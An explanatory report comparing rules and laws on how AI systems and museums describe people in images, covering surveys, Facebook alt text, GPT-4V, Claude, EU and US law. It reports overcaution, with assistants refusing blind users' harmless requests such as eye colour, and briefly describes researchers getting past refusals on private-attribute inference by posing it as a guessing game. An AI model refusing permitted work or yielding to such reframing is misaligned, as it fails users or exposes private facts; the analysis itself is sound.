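| Emotion expression | 2.97 | 3.62 |
| Assertive | 4.69 | 4.89 |
| Likable | 5.04 | 5.16 |
| Intelligent | 5.25 | 5.34 |
| Trustworthy | 5.29 | 5.18 |

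Participants who accepted one of the top four inferences tended to accept the others in that group, and the same held for the bottom four, which were all character traits. The scenario made a clear difference only to acceptance of the top four. Participants rejected the character traits about as firmly for advertising as for hiring.

Engelmann and colleagues write that most participants found inferences about gender, skin colour and emotion expression impermissible in hiring, but the average ratings were close to neutral. On a scale where 4 is neutral, ratings for emotion expression (3.62) and gender (3.82) leaned slightly towards acceptance, and ratings for skin colour (4.19) leaned slightly against it. Skin colour also had the widest spread of ratings of the eight inferences, with a standard deviation of 2.25 across both scenarios, so many people accepted the inference and many others rejected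 it.

### Enough evidence and good consequences

The 29,760 written reasons explain the difference between the groups. The researchers developed categories by hand from samples of the answers, then trained a language model to sort the rest. The model categorized 95% of the test answers correctly.

Participants gave two main kinds of reason. Those whom Engelmann and colleagues call evidentialists considered whether a portrait contains enough information for the conclusion. Those they call pragmatists considered whether the inference would help with the decision, be irrelevant to it, or do harm such as discrimination.

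In both scenarios, about three-quarters of the reasons participants gave for rejecting inferences about character traits were that AI cannot tell such things from a face. But among those who rejected inferring skin colour in hiring, only 5% said that AI could not tell, while 48% said it was irrelevant to the job and 36% said it would do harm. In advertising, some participants thought inferring skin colour was useful because people with different skin colours need different products.

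The minority who accepted the character traits in hiring also reasoned mostly from consequences. In 55% of cases their reason was that the trait matters to employers, and in only 22% that AI can detect it. One participant wanted the AI to assess likability as best it could because likable people do better in teams. This is a poor argument, because a likability score is useful to an employer only if it reflects how likable the applicant is, and that needs evidence first. Engelmann and colleagues go further and ask why anything except evidence should count, since the purpose of an inference has no bearing on whether a face supports it. But evidence alone isn't enough to justify an inference. The participants who objected to inferring skin colour in hiring had a reasonable complaint, even though they believed the inference was accurate.

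Some participants qualified their acceptance of inferences about gender and skin colour. They wrote that lighting can distort skin colour, that skin colour does not necessarily reveal race, and that some people do not fit the categories "male" and "female".

The results for emotion are harder to interpret because "emotion expression" can mean either the look on a face or the feeling behind it. In about two-thirds of the reasons for accepting this inference, participants said that AI can make it. Many of these participants assumed that a face shows what a person feels, which emotion researchers dispute. Others objected that a person can look joyful and feel something else. The ratings therefore don't show how many participants would accept "she is angry" and how many would accept only "her brow is lowered".

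### Specialists and people in other countries

In *AI-Competent Individuals and Laypeople Tend to Oppose Facial Analysis AI*, Ullstein, Engelmann and colleagues (2022) found no significant difference between specialists' and crowdworkers' ratings on any of the same eight inferences, so crowdworkers' judgments may not come from misunderstanding the technology. The specialists were 122 people, mostly graduate and doctoral students, who had passed a test of AI knowledge. The crowdworkers were 122 Americans who knew little about AI. The researchers also checked the results on 102 undergraduates. Specialists and crowdworkers both gave average ratings across the eight inferences of about 3.9 for advertising and 4.5 for hiring.

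With only about 60 people per group in each scenario, the researchers could have missed moderate differences. The groups did give different reasons, with specialists bringing up ethics and discrimination more often and worrying that training data would teach a model society's stereotypes about who looks trustworthy. Some called likability a matter of perspective, which is a deeper objection than a lack of evidence because a better photograph couldn't answer it. One participant wrote that people should describe their own skin colour, much as Bennett's blind interviewees preferred to use the depicted person's own terms.

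Nationality made more difference than expertise. *Attitudes Toward Facial Analysis AI* (Ullstein, Engelmann and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 4,468 people in Argentina, Japan, Kenya and the United States between December 2022 and March 2023. It kept the advertising and hiring scenarios but replaced assertiveness and likability with age and beauty. People in all four countries tended to reject inferences about intelligence and trustworthiness, with averages from 4.8 to 5.1. Inferences about skin colour averaged 3.3 for advertising and 4.1 for hiring, close to the earlier American results, and again divided people more than any other inference.

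In Kenya, 53% of the arguments supported the AI's inferences, compared with 42% in the United States, 38% in Argentina and 31% in Japan. These percentages are approximate, because a language model sorted most of the answers and was less accurate than the one in the first study. Age differences may also account for part of the gap between countries, since about half the Kenyan participants were under 35, while 45% of the Japanese participants were 55 or older.

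Participants raised new objections to the new items. Many said that beauty is subjective. Others pointed out that some attributes change or can be disguised, since an emotion may last only a moment and make-up can alter how old someone looks. In every country, people called inferences irrelevant more often in the hiring scenario than in the advertising one.

### From job applications to image descriptions

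None of these surveys asked about describing a picture to someone who cannot see it, and participants' reasons based on consequences may not apply there. Participants considered whether an attribute would be useful to an advertiser or an employer. Skin colour is irrelevant to most jobs, but it can matter to a blind reader of a news story about racial profiling. Accessibility also cannot be ranked between advertising and hiring by its stakes, because in both of those scenarios a company profits from the inference, whereas a description gives a blind reader information that sighted people already have.

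The inferences also differ in form. The software in the surveys assigned a category, and the company acted on it without necessarily telling anyone. The wording of a description can limit what it claims, but participants rated "gender" as a single item, so they could not accept "appears to be a woman" while rejecting "is a woman", or prefer "a person with long hair" to both. The software also used only a face, whereas a photograph may show clothes, a setting or a name card, and the page around it may have a caption.

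Reasons based on evidence carry over better to image descriptions. If a face does not reveal intelligence to an employer, it does not reveal intelligence to a blind reader either, so the people who rejected that inference in both scenarios would probably reject it in a description too. Their agreement is evidence of what they would accept, but measuring what faces reveal takes a different kind of study.

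A survey with much the same design could test image description directly. It would replace the employer with a blind reader asking about a photograph, and participants would rate several wordings of the same attribute. The participants would need to include blind people and people who are often misdescribed, because both groups have more at stake than the average crowdworker.

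## Comparing the rules already in use

Organisations that describe people in images had to decide what to say without such a survey. A social network, museums, sellers of face analysis software and developers of chat assistants have made conflicting rules. Facebook banned gender words from its automatic alt text, while Cooper Hewitt, a design museum in New York, mentions gender when a person's presentation makes it clear. Museums name the famous people in their pictures, while OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the assistant Claude, have told their models not to recognise anyone by face.

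Part of the disagreement comes from scale. When Hanley and colleagues compared Facebook with two museums in 2021, users were uploading 350 million images to Facebook every day, while the Museum of Contemporary Art Chicago had 2,500 pieces in its collection. A curator has time to find out how the person in a portrait describes themselves, but Facebook had to describe each photo as soon as it arrived.

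### How Facebook chose its words

When it launched in 2016, Facebook's tool could only pick from a fixed list of concepts, so the company set most of its policy on people by deciding what went on that list. Hanley and colleagues used the company's research paper, its website and press coverage to reconstruct how it made the list.

1. Thirty annotators reviewed photos from a random set of 200,000 and chose three to ten prominent concepts for each image.
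2. Facebook ranked the concepts by frequency and kept the top 200.
3. It removed 103 of these because people might dispute their meaning, because they were hard to define visually or because an algorithm would struggle to learn them. That left 97.
4. The finished system mentioned a concept only if it was at least about 80% confident that the photo showed it. For a few sensitive concepts, the threshold was as high as 98%.

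In the third step, Facebook's researchers removed "woman", "man", "girl" and "boy", explaining that gender is more complex, personal and dependent on culture than a photo can show. They also removed "young" and "happy" as vague and dependent on context, but kept "baby", "child", "smiling", "eyeglasses", "beard" and "jewelry". The list therefore included smiling, a visible feature, but not happiness, a trait inference, although its designers were mainly trying to avoid vague words. Readers could still infer gender, since "beard" gives most of them a strong hint.

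The thresholds in the fourth step limit one kind of error. If the system's confidence is well calibrated, tags that it gives with exactly 98% confidence are wrong one time in fifty, so a million of them would include 20,000 mistakes. Facebook's researchers were thinking of Google's labelling of Black people as gorillas, and worried that a blind user might unknowingly repeat such a mistake in a comment.

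Requiring high confidence before software names a category does not settle what the category means. Facebook's paper did not mention race, but a company representative told a reporter that the system would need much higher confidence than usual before suggesting it. That confidence estimates how likely the software's answer is to match the labels it learned from. If annotators assigned those labels by looking at strangers, the software can be 99% confident that they would label a woman Latina even if she is not. Hanley and colleagues therefore separate uncertainty about technical accuracy from uncertainty about social categories and about when a category matters in a given picture.

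Facebook also tried telling users how confident it was in each tag. Users found the figures "cumbersome and hard to interpret", so the company instead began every description with "Image may contain". Readers can tell from this phrase that any tag may be wrong, but not which one is.

The descriptions were often too sparse to be useful. For a 2017 exhibition, an artist ran the tool on a photograph of President Kennedy's motorcade moments before his assassination, and it produced "Ten people, car." Chancey Fleet, an accessibility advocate, called the tool "famously useless in the blind community". In January 2021 Facebook expanded the list to 1,200 concepts and said it had trained the new model to work equally well across skin tones, ages and genders. It did not say whether gender words were still on the blocklist.

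Facebook's policy on naming people in photos changed twice. Participants in its early research had asked for names, but Facebook withheld them to protect the privacy of the people pictured. Matt King, an accessibility specialist at the company, objected that if everyone else could see that a picture showed Donald Trump, he should be able to know too. Facebook later added the names of users who had opted in to face recognition. In November 2021 the company, by then called Meta, announced that it was shutting down its face recognition system. Automatic alt text would still count the people in a photo but would no longer name them.

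### Two museums

Cooper Hewitt presumes that a describer should share whatever a sighted person can see. It warns its writers that an instinct for "political correctness" tends to make them withhold information. MCA Chicago's guidelines are similar, and the consultant Sina Bahram advised both museums.

The two museums differ on whether writers can state gender from appearance alone. MCA's writers use "person" unless gender is "clearly evident and verifiable". Cooper Hewitt's writers state gender where it is "clearly performed and/or verifiable", so appearance can be enough, and the museum's sample descriptions use gendered terms throughout. When the gender is unknown, they write "person" and "they" and describe the features a sighted visitor would see. Writers at either museum would call the speaker at the public meeting a person, because the speaker's gender is unclear from the photograph.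 If the speaker clearly presented as a woman, Cooper Hewitt's writers could say so from the photograph alone, while MCA's would have to verify it first.

Both museums describe skin where it is clearly visible, using "light-skinned" and "dark-skinned" as the basic terms. Cooper Hewitt also recommends the names of the emoji skin tones, which range from light to dark. It requires the writer to have verified a person's identity before using ethnic terms such as "Asian", but permits "black" and "white" wherever the skin tone is obvious, which treats a social category as a colour. MCA permits "black", like "Latino" and "Asian", only when the category is both obvious and known.

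MCA describes race and skin only when they are important to understanding the image. Writers could apply this rule unevenly, because they may consider race important only when someone is not white. Nearly all of Cooper Hewitt's sample descriptions state skin tone, so its writers less often have to decide whether to mention it. MCA calls its rule "in development", and both museums intend to keep revising their guidelines.

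Both museums supply age terms ranging from "baby" and "toddler" to "adult" and "older person", and neither requires anyone to check a person's actual age. The terms describe apparent age, but they are broad enough that a small misjudgement rarely changes the word. Facebook rejected "young" and had no equivalent terms for adults.

Only Cooper Hewitt addresses disability. It asks its writers to describe physical disabilities, but its examples mention a wheelchair and never use the word "disabled". Hanley and colleagues could not tell whether the museum wants writers to call the person disabled or only mention the equipment.

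Both museums name recognisable public figures. Cooper Hewitt asks for a description as well as a name, and its sample text for a painting of Michelle Obama gives her name and her skin tone. The museum advises that naming a private individual may be inappropriate when their identity is not important in context. It also offers a short and a long description of the same image. Screen readers read the short one by default, and visitors can choose the long one.

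Hanley and colleagues compared stated policies but did not audit Facebook's output or the museums' catalogues. Cooper Hewitt's gendered samples suggest writers may follow the permissive part of a rule more readily than the cautious part.

### Software that labels faces

Companies also sell image analysis to other businesses, which decide what to do with the labels. In 2020 Google changed its Cloud Vision service to return "person" instead of "man" or "woman", saying that gender can't be inferred from appearance. The service still rated how likely a face was to show joy, sorrow, anger or surprise. In April 2021 Amazon's Rekognition service still classified faces as male or female, which Amazon described as a prediction based on physical appearance. Microsoft's captioning service seemed to Hanley and colleagues to mention gender in only some captions.

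Microsoft went furthest. In June 2022, Sarah Bird announced in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that the company would retire the parts of its Face service that inferred emotional states, gender and age, along with those that detected smiles, facial hair, hair and makeup. New customers lost access immediately, and existing customers had a year to stop using the features. Microsoft stopped offering emotion inference partly because scientists don't agree on what emotions are, and partly because it doubted whether the inferences hold across regions and groups of people.

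The list combined different kinds of statement. A beard is visible, an age is an estimate, and an emotion is internal. A rule that treats them alike is easy to enforce, but it removes reliable information along with the guesses.

Microsoft made an exception for accessibility, keeping the features for controlled uses that help people with disabilities, including its own app Seeing AI. The exception depends on who is asking and why, not on what the software can tell from a face. One of Bennett's participants had already found Seeing AI's guesses about age and gender inconsistent.

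### GPT-4V and the Be My Eyes testers

A service that returns fixed labels can drop "woman" by deleting it from a list. A chat assistant answers in free text, so its developer has to decide which kinds of question it should refuse. In 2023 OpenAI trained GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, to refuse three kinds of request about people:

- **Identity.** The model would not name the person in a photograph, or judge whether two photographs showed the same person.
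- **Sensitive traits.** It would not state a person's age or race, among other traits.
- **Ungrounded inferences.** It would not guess what sort of personality a person has, or which of several people is more dangerous.

OpenAI added the refusals after testers saw how an early version of the model behaved without them. When a tester asked it to advise a woman in a picture, it focused on her weight and on body positivity. OpenAI also tested the model by asking it to choose a person's race, gender or age from five options, and accuracy was similar across groups. The company still had the model refuse to state sensitive traits, mainly because it reasoned that equally accurate answers could still harm some groups more than others, depending on how people used them.

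GPT-4V refused nearly every request to name someone, and OpenAI reported that it had reduced the model's accuracy at naming people to 0%. In tests of ungrounded inference, the model refused every request, but only half of those refusals had the short, plain style that OpenAI wanted, up from 7.5% before the additional training. These results come from OpenAI's own test questions. A model that refused every question about people would also score 100%, and OpenAI did not report how often GPT-4V refused harmless ones.

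Blind users soon ran into that problem. Be My Eyes, which connects blind people with sighted volunteers, built GPT-4V into a tool called Be My AI and began testing it with almost 200 blind and low-vision people in March 2023. By September the tool had 16,000 testers, who requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day. They repeatedly asked what people looked like, including people they met, people in social media posts and themselves.

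In July 2023, Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* that Be My Eyes had stopped describing faces to one tester, Jonathan Mosen, and told him it had obscured them for privacy reasons. That September, OpenAI wrote that it was designing a way for the app to describe faces without naming anyone. It left open whether blind people should get special consideration in general, a question Microsoft had answered for Seeing AI the year before. Permission in one product did not automatically extend to others. In the later diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, a different app built on an OpenAI model still refused to state someone's eye colour.

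### What OpenAI reports in 2026

OpenAI continued to publish tests of these rules for a time. Its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini had a section on naming people and ungrounded inference. The vision sections of three cards from 2026 cover other risks.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May, describes tests in which the model received forbidden requests that combined text and images and concerned hate, extremism, self-harm or erotic content. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, reports the same four categories. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, avoided forbidden answers in 97.5% of the extremism tests and 99.9% of the hate tests, with the other two categories in between. In September, OpenAI repeated these tests for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and found that the new model generally did better than Sol. None of the three vision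 sections reports whether a model names strangers or guesses their race, age or feelings.

Two other tests are related but do not cover how a model treats people in photographs. In a bias test of GPT-5.5 Instant, a user gives a name more common among men or among women, and a grader looks for stereotyped differences in the answers. This measures how the model treats its user. OpenAI also had GPT-5.6 Sol answer a sample of past ChatGPT conversations to estimate how often it would break its content rules in practice, but excluded conversations that contained anything besides text.

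The missing results do not show that OpenAI has abandoned its 2023 rules. A company may stop reporting a test because its models always pass, because its policy has changed, or because newer risks seem more urgent. But people outside the company can no longer learn from these sections whether the rules have changed or whether the models follow them.

### Privacy in OpenAI's Model Spec

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave, commits OpenAI to protecting individuals' privacy in their interactions with AI. It ranks its instructions by authority. A model must follow root rules whatever anyone asks, but developers or users can change many of the others. Images have no authority of their own, so if a sign in a photograph reads "Tell the viewer that this man is a thief", the model should treat the words as part of the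 scene, not as an order.

An exception for material that the user supplies matters most for photographs. A model may translate, summarise or reformat such material even if it would refuse to provide the same information otherwise. In OpenAI's example, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. The model should comply because the user already has the information. But it must not add forbidden information that the user did not supply, even for research, and other policies still apply.

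In the public meeting example, this reasoning distinguishes reading a name from recognising a face. A model that repeats "Leela Marsh" from the card in front of the speaker only transcribes the user's image, whereas a model that recognises her without a card adds a name the user did not have. The exception gives less guidance about race or age. The user's photograph shows the speaker's brown skin and grey hair, but the model infers that she is "South Asian" and "in her sixties".

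OpenAI has since revised the document at least twice. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an update in August 2026 that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This bears on questions such as "Why is she so angry?", which assume something a photograph may not show. In October the company reorganised the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI, 2026). Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), and those people include anyone shown in a photograph.

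Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the overall approach similar. The commitments OpenAI calls red lines, including the one on privacy, had not changed. But OpenAI now gives more weight to preventing the exposure of private personal information when it explains the purpose of root rules, and it also cautions models against revealing such information in new guidance on using context. Mowshowitz criticised many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which makes them poor guides to hard cases. One hard case is whether to tell a blind user that a stranger looks South Asian, since honesty, care and the user's intent may each favour a different answer.

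### Claude and face blindness

Anthropic put its best-known rule about images in a system prompt, the text the company places at the start of every conversation. In July 2024, the company instructed Claude 3.5 Sonnet to respond as if it were "completely face blind". Claude was not to name anyone in an image, imply that it recognised them, or mention details it could know only by recognising them, such as the office a politician had held. If the user supplied a name, Claude could discuss the named person but could not confirm that the image showed them.

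The words "as if" make this a rule about what Claude says. Anthropic did not claim that the model was unable to recognise faces. The comparison with face blindness gives little guidance on anything besides naming. A person who cannot recognise faces can still see that someone looks about sixty, looks like a woman or is scowling, so the instruction left Claude free to say so. Such a person can also read a name badge, but Anthropic's flat ban on naming anyone in the image left it unclear whether Claude could repeat the name on it.

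Anthropic's system prompts apply to its own website and apps, not to products that developers build directly on Claude. The company's vision guide for those developers has listed naming people as a limitation, explaining that Anthropic's policies forbid this use and that Claude will refuse.

By 2026, some instructions about images could be sent after the opening prompt. The April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, published in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, lists an "image_reminder" among the messages Anthropic may send to Claude during a conversation. Anthropic sends these messages when a classifier flags what the user wrote or some other condition applies. The list does not describe the image reminder's contents. A rule delivered this way can be stricter without affecting every conversation, but a user who has read the opening prompt may not know the rule exists.

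### Google, Meta and smart glasses

Google has set a different rule for naming people. In its cloud documentation for Gemini, its main family of models, it has told developers that the models are not meant to identify people in images unless they are celebrities. The rule resembles the museums' distinction between public figures and private individuals. It would satisfy King's complaint about pictures of Donald Trump, but someone has to decide who counts as a celebrity. A retired nurse who appears once in the local newspaper probably does not count.

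Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can run them. Meta cannot insert reminders into a model's conversations once a developer has downloaded the model, so the company relies partly on terms of use. Its policy for Llama 3.2, the first Llama models to accept images, forbids people to infer private or sensitive information about others, including their identity, health or demographic details, unless they have obtained the legal right to do so. The policy applies to whoever runs the model and does not specify how the model should describe people. A developer who complies with the law could therefore build either a cautious alt text tool or one that states everyone's apparent race.

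With smart glasses, these rules also affect people who have not posted a photograph. Meta sells camera glasses whose assistant can describe what the wearer is facing, and in May 2025 it announced an accessibility setting for more detailed descriptions. The glasses can also connect a blind wearer to a Be My Eyes volunteer, who can use their own judgement about what to say.

Rules for the assistant do not control what other software does with the camera's video. In October 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, streamed video from a pair of Meta's glasses to a computer. Their program, which did not use Meta's assistant, searched the web for each face in the video, and a language model helped extract names and other personal details from the results.

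### Private facts in pictures without people

The company rules mostly concern faces, but a photograph can reveal private facts about someone who is not in it. In *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (2024), Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues examined ordinary pictures posted on Reddit. They chose pictures in which the clues came from things such as a room, a street or a collection of belongings, rather than from a direct view of a person. Human annotators then recorded what they could infer about the person who posted each picture, including location, sex, age, occupation and income.

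The researchers gave the same pictures to seven vision-language models. The best reached 77.6% accuracy, and the more capable models generally did better. When a model refused a direct question about the person who posted the picture, the researchers could often get an answer by presenting the task as a guessing game. Facebook's blocklist and Anthropic's face-blindness rule would have been irrelevant, since there was usually no face to describe or name to withhold.

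The annotators' judgements served as the correct answers, so 77.6% measures how often the model agreed with a careful human. If both inferred from a pink bedroom that its owner was a woman, their shared stereotype would count as a success. The result also applies only to pictures in which annotators could find clues. But the models of 2024 are now old, and the study gives no reason to expect newer ones to be worse at such inferences.

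The study exposes a weakness in rules that list forbidden questions. "What is her income?" is easy to recognise as a request for private information, but "Describe this living room and estimate what the furniture cost" is harder to recognise, even though the answer may reveal much the same thing. To block every such request, a developer would have to stop the model from describing rooms. OpenAI's rule against ungrounded inference does not help when the clues are good, because the inference is then grounded. The inference is still objectionable because the person who posted the picture did not mean to reveal the fact.

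### The rules side by side

The table compares the published rules. "No statement" means that Hanley and colleagues found no public policy on the attribute. A dash means that the rules described above do not cover the attribute, though the organisation may address it elsewhere.

| Organisation and date | Gender | Race and skin | Age | Disability | Emotion | Naming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, automatic alt text, 2016–2021 | Never | Race only at very high confidence; no statement on skin tone | "Baby" and "child", not "young" | No statement | "Smiling", not "happy" | Users who opted in, until Meta ended face recognition in 2021 |
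| Cooper Hewitt, as of 2021 | If clearly performed or verifiable | Skin tone; "black" or "white" if obvious; ethnicity if verified | Broad terms | Described; examples name equipment | – | Public figures, with a description |
| MCA Chicago, as of 2021 | If clearly evident and verifiable | Skin tone; race if obvious and known | Broad terms | No statement | – | Recognisable figures |
| Google, Cloud Vision, 2020 | Removed | – | – | – | Rates likelihood of four emotions | – |
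| Microsoft, Face service, 2022 | Withdrawn, except for accessibility | – | Withdrawn, except for accessibility | – | Withdrawn, except for accessibility | – |
| OpenAI, GPT-4V, 2023 | – | Refuses to state race | Refuses | – | – | Refuses |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | – | – | – | – | – | Never |
| Google, Gemini documentation | – | – | – | – | – | Celebrities only |
| Meta, Llama 3.2 policy, 2024 | Inference needs a legal right | Inference needs a legal right | Inference needs a legal right | Inference about health needs a legal right | – | Needs a legal right |

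Every chat assistant in the table has a rule on naming people, but only Cooper Hewitt tells its writers to describe disability. The assistants' rows also have the most dashes. A museum writer can look up whether to write "older person" or "woman", while an assistant's user usually has to upload a photograph and see what it says.

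## Checking what the law forbids and requires

EU and US law restrict what software may infer from a face and require many websites to provide text alternatives for their images, but neither specifies how to describe a person. The clearest prohibitions cover employers and schools. The legal status of a description written for a blind reader is less certain, mainly because of European data protection law.

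### Two bans in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, an EU regulation that entered into force in August 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk. It binds providers, which develop or sell a system, and deployers, which use one professionally. The Act's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* contains two bans that affect descriptions of people.

- **Emotions.** Nobody may sell or use AI to infer a person's emotions in workplaces or educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons.
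- **Sensitive categories.** Nobody may sell or use a system that sorts individuals by their biometric data to work out their race, politics, religion or philosophy, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation.

A company that breaks either ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives examples of both: a call centre that tracks its employees' anger by webcam, and a social media platform that sorts people by their assumed sexual orientation.

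The emotion ban depends on the difference between an expression and a feeling. Recital 18, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by the German data protection firm DATUREX, counts happiness, anger and shame as emotions but excludes pain and fatigue as physical states. It also excludes readily apparent expressions, such as a smile or frown, unless the system uses them to infer an emotion. The ban therefore covers "angry" but not "brow lowered", which matches the line between a trait inference and a visible feature.

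The law is less clear when software and a person share the work. Bird & Bird's *What is an emotion recognition system under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* asks what happens if the software detects only a smile and a human concludes that the person is happy. The Act doesn't specify who must draw the inference.

The European Commission issued guidelines on the bans in February 2025. The guidelines apply the ban on workplace emotion recognition to recruitment and probation as well as to existing staff, according to HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*. Conventus Law's *New EU AI Act Guidelines* reports that they also advise reading the bans narrowly because the penalties are high.

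### What counts as biometric data

Both bans concern conclusions drawn from biometric data. The Act defines this as personal data, such as a facial image, that results from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026), the data need not be capable of identifying anyone, so a system that infers emotions from facial expressions or posture uses biometric data even if it cannot identify the person.

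The draft excludes sorting people by clothes and accessories, such as scarves, hats or crosses, from biometric categorisation. A system that infers "Christian" from a necklace is therefore not performing biometric categorisation, but one that infers it from a face is. The draft does not list wheelchairs, but the same reasoning suggests that recognising one is object recognition rather than biometric categorisation.

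The table shows how the Act treats inferences about living people in December 2026.

| What the system reports | Treatment under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Race, beliefs or sexual orientation, from biometric data | Forbidden since 2 February 2025, with exceptions for labelling lawfully acquired datasets and for some police work |
| Emotion, at work or in education | Forbidden since 2 February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons |
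| Emotion, elsewhere | Deployer must inform the people affected since 2 August 2026; high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 |
| Ethnic origin or health, from biometric data | Same as emotion elsewhere |
| Age or gender, from biometric data | Deployer must inform the people affected since 2 August 2026 |
| A smile or frown, with no conclusion about feelings | Outside the emotion rules |
| Clothes and accessories | Outside the categorisation rules |

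The duties for high-risk systems include risk management, documentation and human oversight. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2027 for these uses because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The postponement does not affect the two bans.

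The ban covers race but not ethnic origin, which the Commission's draft guidelines treat as high-risk. This distinction is awkward for anyone describing a photograph, because "South Asian" could be either. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. The guidelines will not be binding, but regulators will use them as a starting point.

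The 2026 regulation also helps developers who want to test for bias. To check whether a model mentions race more often for some groups than others, a developer needs to know or estimate the race of the people in the test images. A new Article 4a allows developers of any AI system to process such sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias. They must first establish that synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate, and they must keep the data secure, not share it with anyone, and delete it afterwards.

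### Does one caption fall under the Act?

A general-purpose assistant that describes a photograph as showing "an angry Black woman" has inferred an emotion and a race from someone's appearance. If the Act's rules apply whenever a system does this, they affect most vision-language models.

The definitions suggest the opposite, because they depend on a system's purpose. An emotion recognition system is one "for the purpose of" identifying or inferring emotions or intentions, and a biometric categorisation system is one for assigning people to categories. A general describer's purpose is to report what is in a picture. The Commission's draft adds that categorisation typically means checking whether someone belongs to a group with a predefined characteristic, which fits a fixed set of labels better than free text. A narrow reading of the bans also favours excluding incidental remarks from their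 scope.

The duty to inform people would be hard to apply to captions. The European Commission (2026) explains in its July transparency guidelines that this duty covers recorded material as well as live cameras. Its examples of how to inform people are a pop-up before a computer game and a notice at the entrance to an exhibition room. A describer has no comparable way to inform a stranger in an old photograph. This suggests legislators did not have captions in mind, but it doesn't exempt captions from the duty.

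The Act exempts a categorisation feature if it is both ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. Image describers probably cannot rely on this exemption, because they can work without stating anyone's race.

These rules therefore probably don't cover a single caption in which the emotion or category is incidental, but they probably do cover an app whose maker advertises that it tells users how people feel. The user's purpose also matters, because the emotion ban covers using a system as well as selling one. A manager who asks an ordinary chatbot which employees look resentful is using AI to infer emotions at work, whatever the chatbot's developer intended. A blind employee who asks whether a colleague looks upset would have to rely on the medical exception, because the ban has no exception for accessibility.

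### When a guess becomes sensitive data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information about any identifiable living person. Unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent, Article 9(1) forbids organisations to process data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. The ban also covers genetic data, data about health, sex life or sexual orientation, and the use of biometric data to identify someone uniquely. Article 9(1) does not list age or gender.

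Three rulings by the EU Court of Justice have made "revealing" a broad term.

- In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), Lithuanian law required the online publication of declarations of interests that could name the declarant's partner. The court held that a partner's name can indirectly reveal sexual orientation, which makes it sensitive data.
- In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), which concerned data about people's visits to websites and apps, the court held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it.
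- In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the court treated online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data, even though the customer might have been buying for someone else.

A wrong guess about ethnicity can therefore still be sensitive data. Cautious wording doesn't help much, because "appears to be South Asian" still links an identifiable person to an ethnic origin.

Visible features are harder to classify. According to a recital of the GDPR, not every photograph should be treated as sensitive data. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, took a similar position in its 2020 guidelines on video devices. It said that footage of someone wearing glasses or using a wheelchair is not sensitive in itself, but becomes so if an organisation processes it to deduce something sensitive. On that view, "a person in a wheelchair" is a safer description than "a disabled person".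 The later rulings cast some doubt on this view, since the court held that a company's aim is irrelevant, but none of the three concerned photographs.

### Face templates in Illinois

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is among the strictest American laws on face data, and it lets individuals sue. Private companies must inform people in writing and get a written release before they collect a biometric identifier, such as a fingerprint or a scan of face geometry. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Since 2024, repeated collection from the same person by the same method counts as one violation.

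The statute's definition of a biometric identifier excludes photographs, demographic data and physical descriptions such as height, weight, hair colour and eye colour. A sentence saying that someone has brown eyes is therefore not a biometric identifier. The assistant in the diary study that refused to state eye colour may have been following a company rule, but this law did not require it to refuse.

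A face template is a set of measurements that software compares with those of other faces to find a match. Facebook paid $650 million to settle claims that its photo-tagging feature had created templates without consent. A vision-language model also turns a face into numbers, but uses them to generate text.

*Zellmer v. Meta Platforms* (2024) suggests that this difference matters. A man who had never used Facebook sued because the company had analysed his face in friends' photographs. A federal appeals court ruled against him on this claim because the numbers Facebook computed for non-users could not identify them. By the same reasoning, a model's visual tokens would be outside the law if nobody could use them to identify a person. That condition is less likely to hold for a model that can recognise some faces and has only learned to withhold the names. The court is in California, and Illinois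 courts don't have to follow its ruling.

### Laws that require descriptions

The most widely used technical standard is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), from the World Wide Web Consortium. Its first criterion requires non-text content to have a text alternative that "serves the equivalent purpose". Purely decorative images are exempt. The criterion is at Level A, the lowest of three levels, so a site must also meet it to reach Level AA.

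The EU's European Accessibility Act has applied since 28 June 2025 to consumer services such as online shops, banking, e-books and transport ticketing. It requires alternatives to non-text content but exempts service businesses with fewer than ten staff and a small turnover. A separate 2016 directive covers public bodies' websites and apps.

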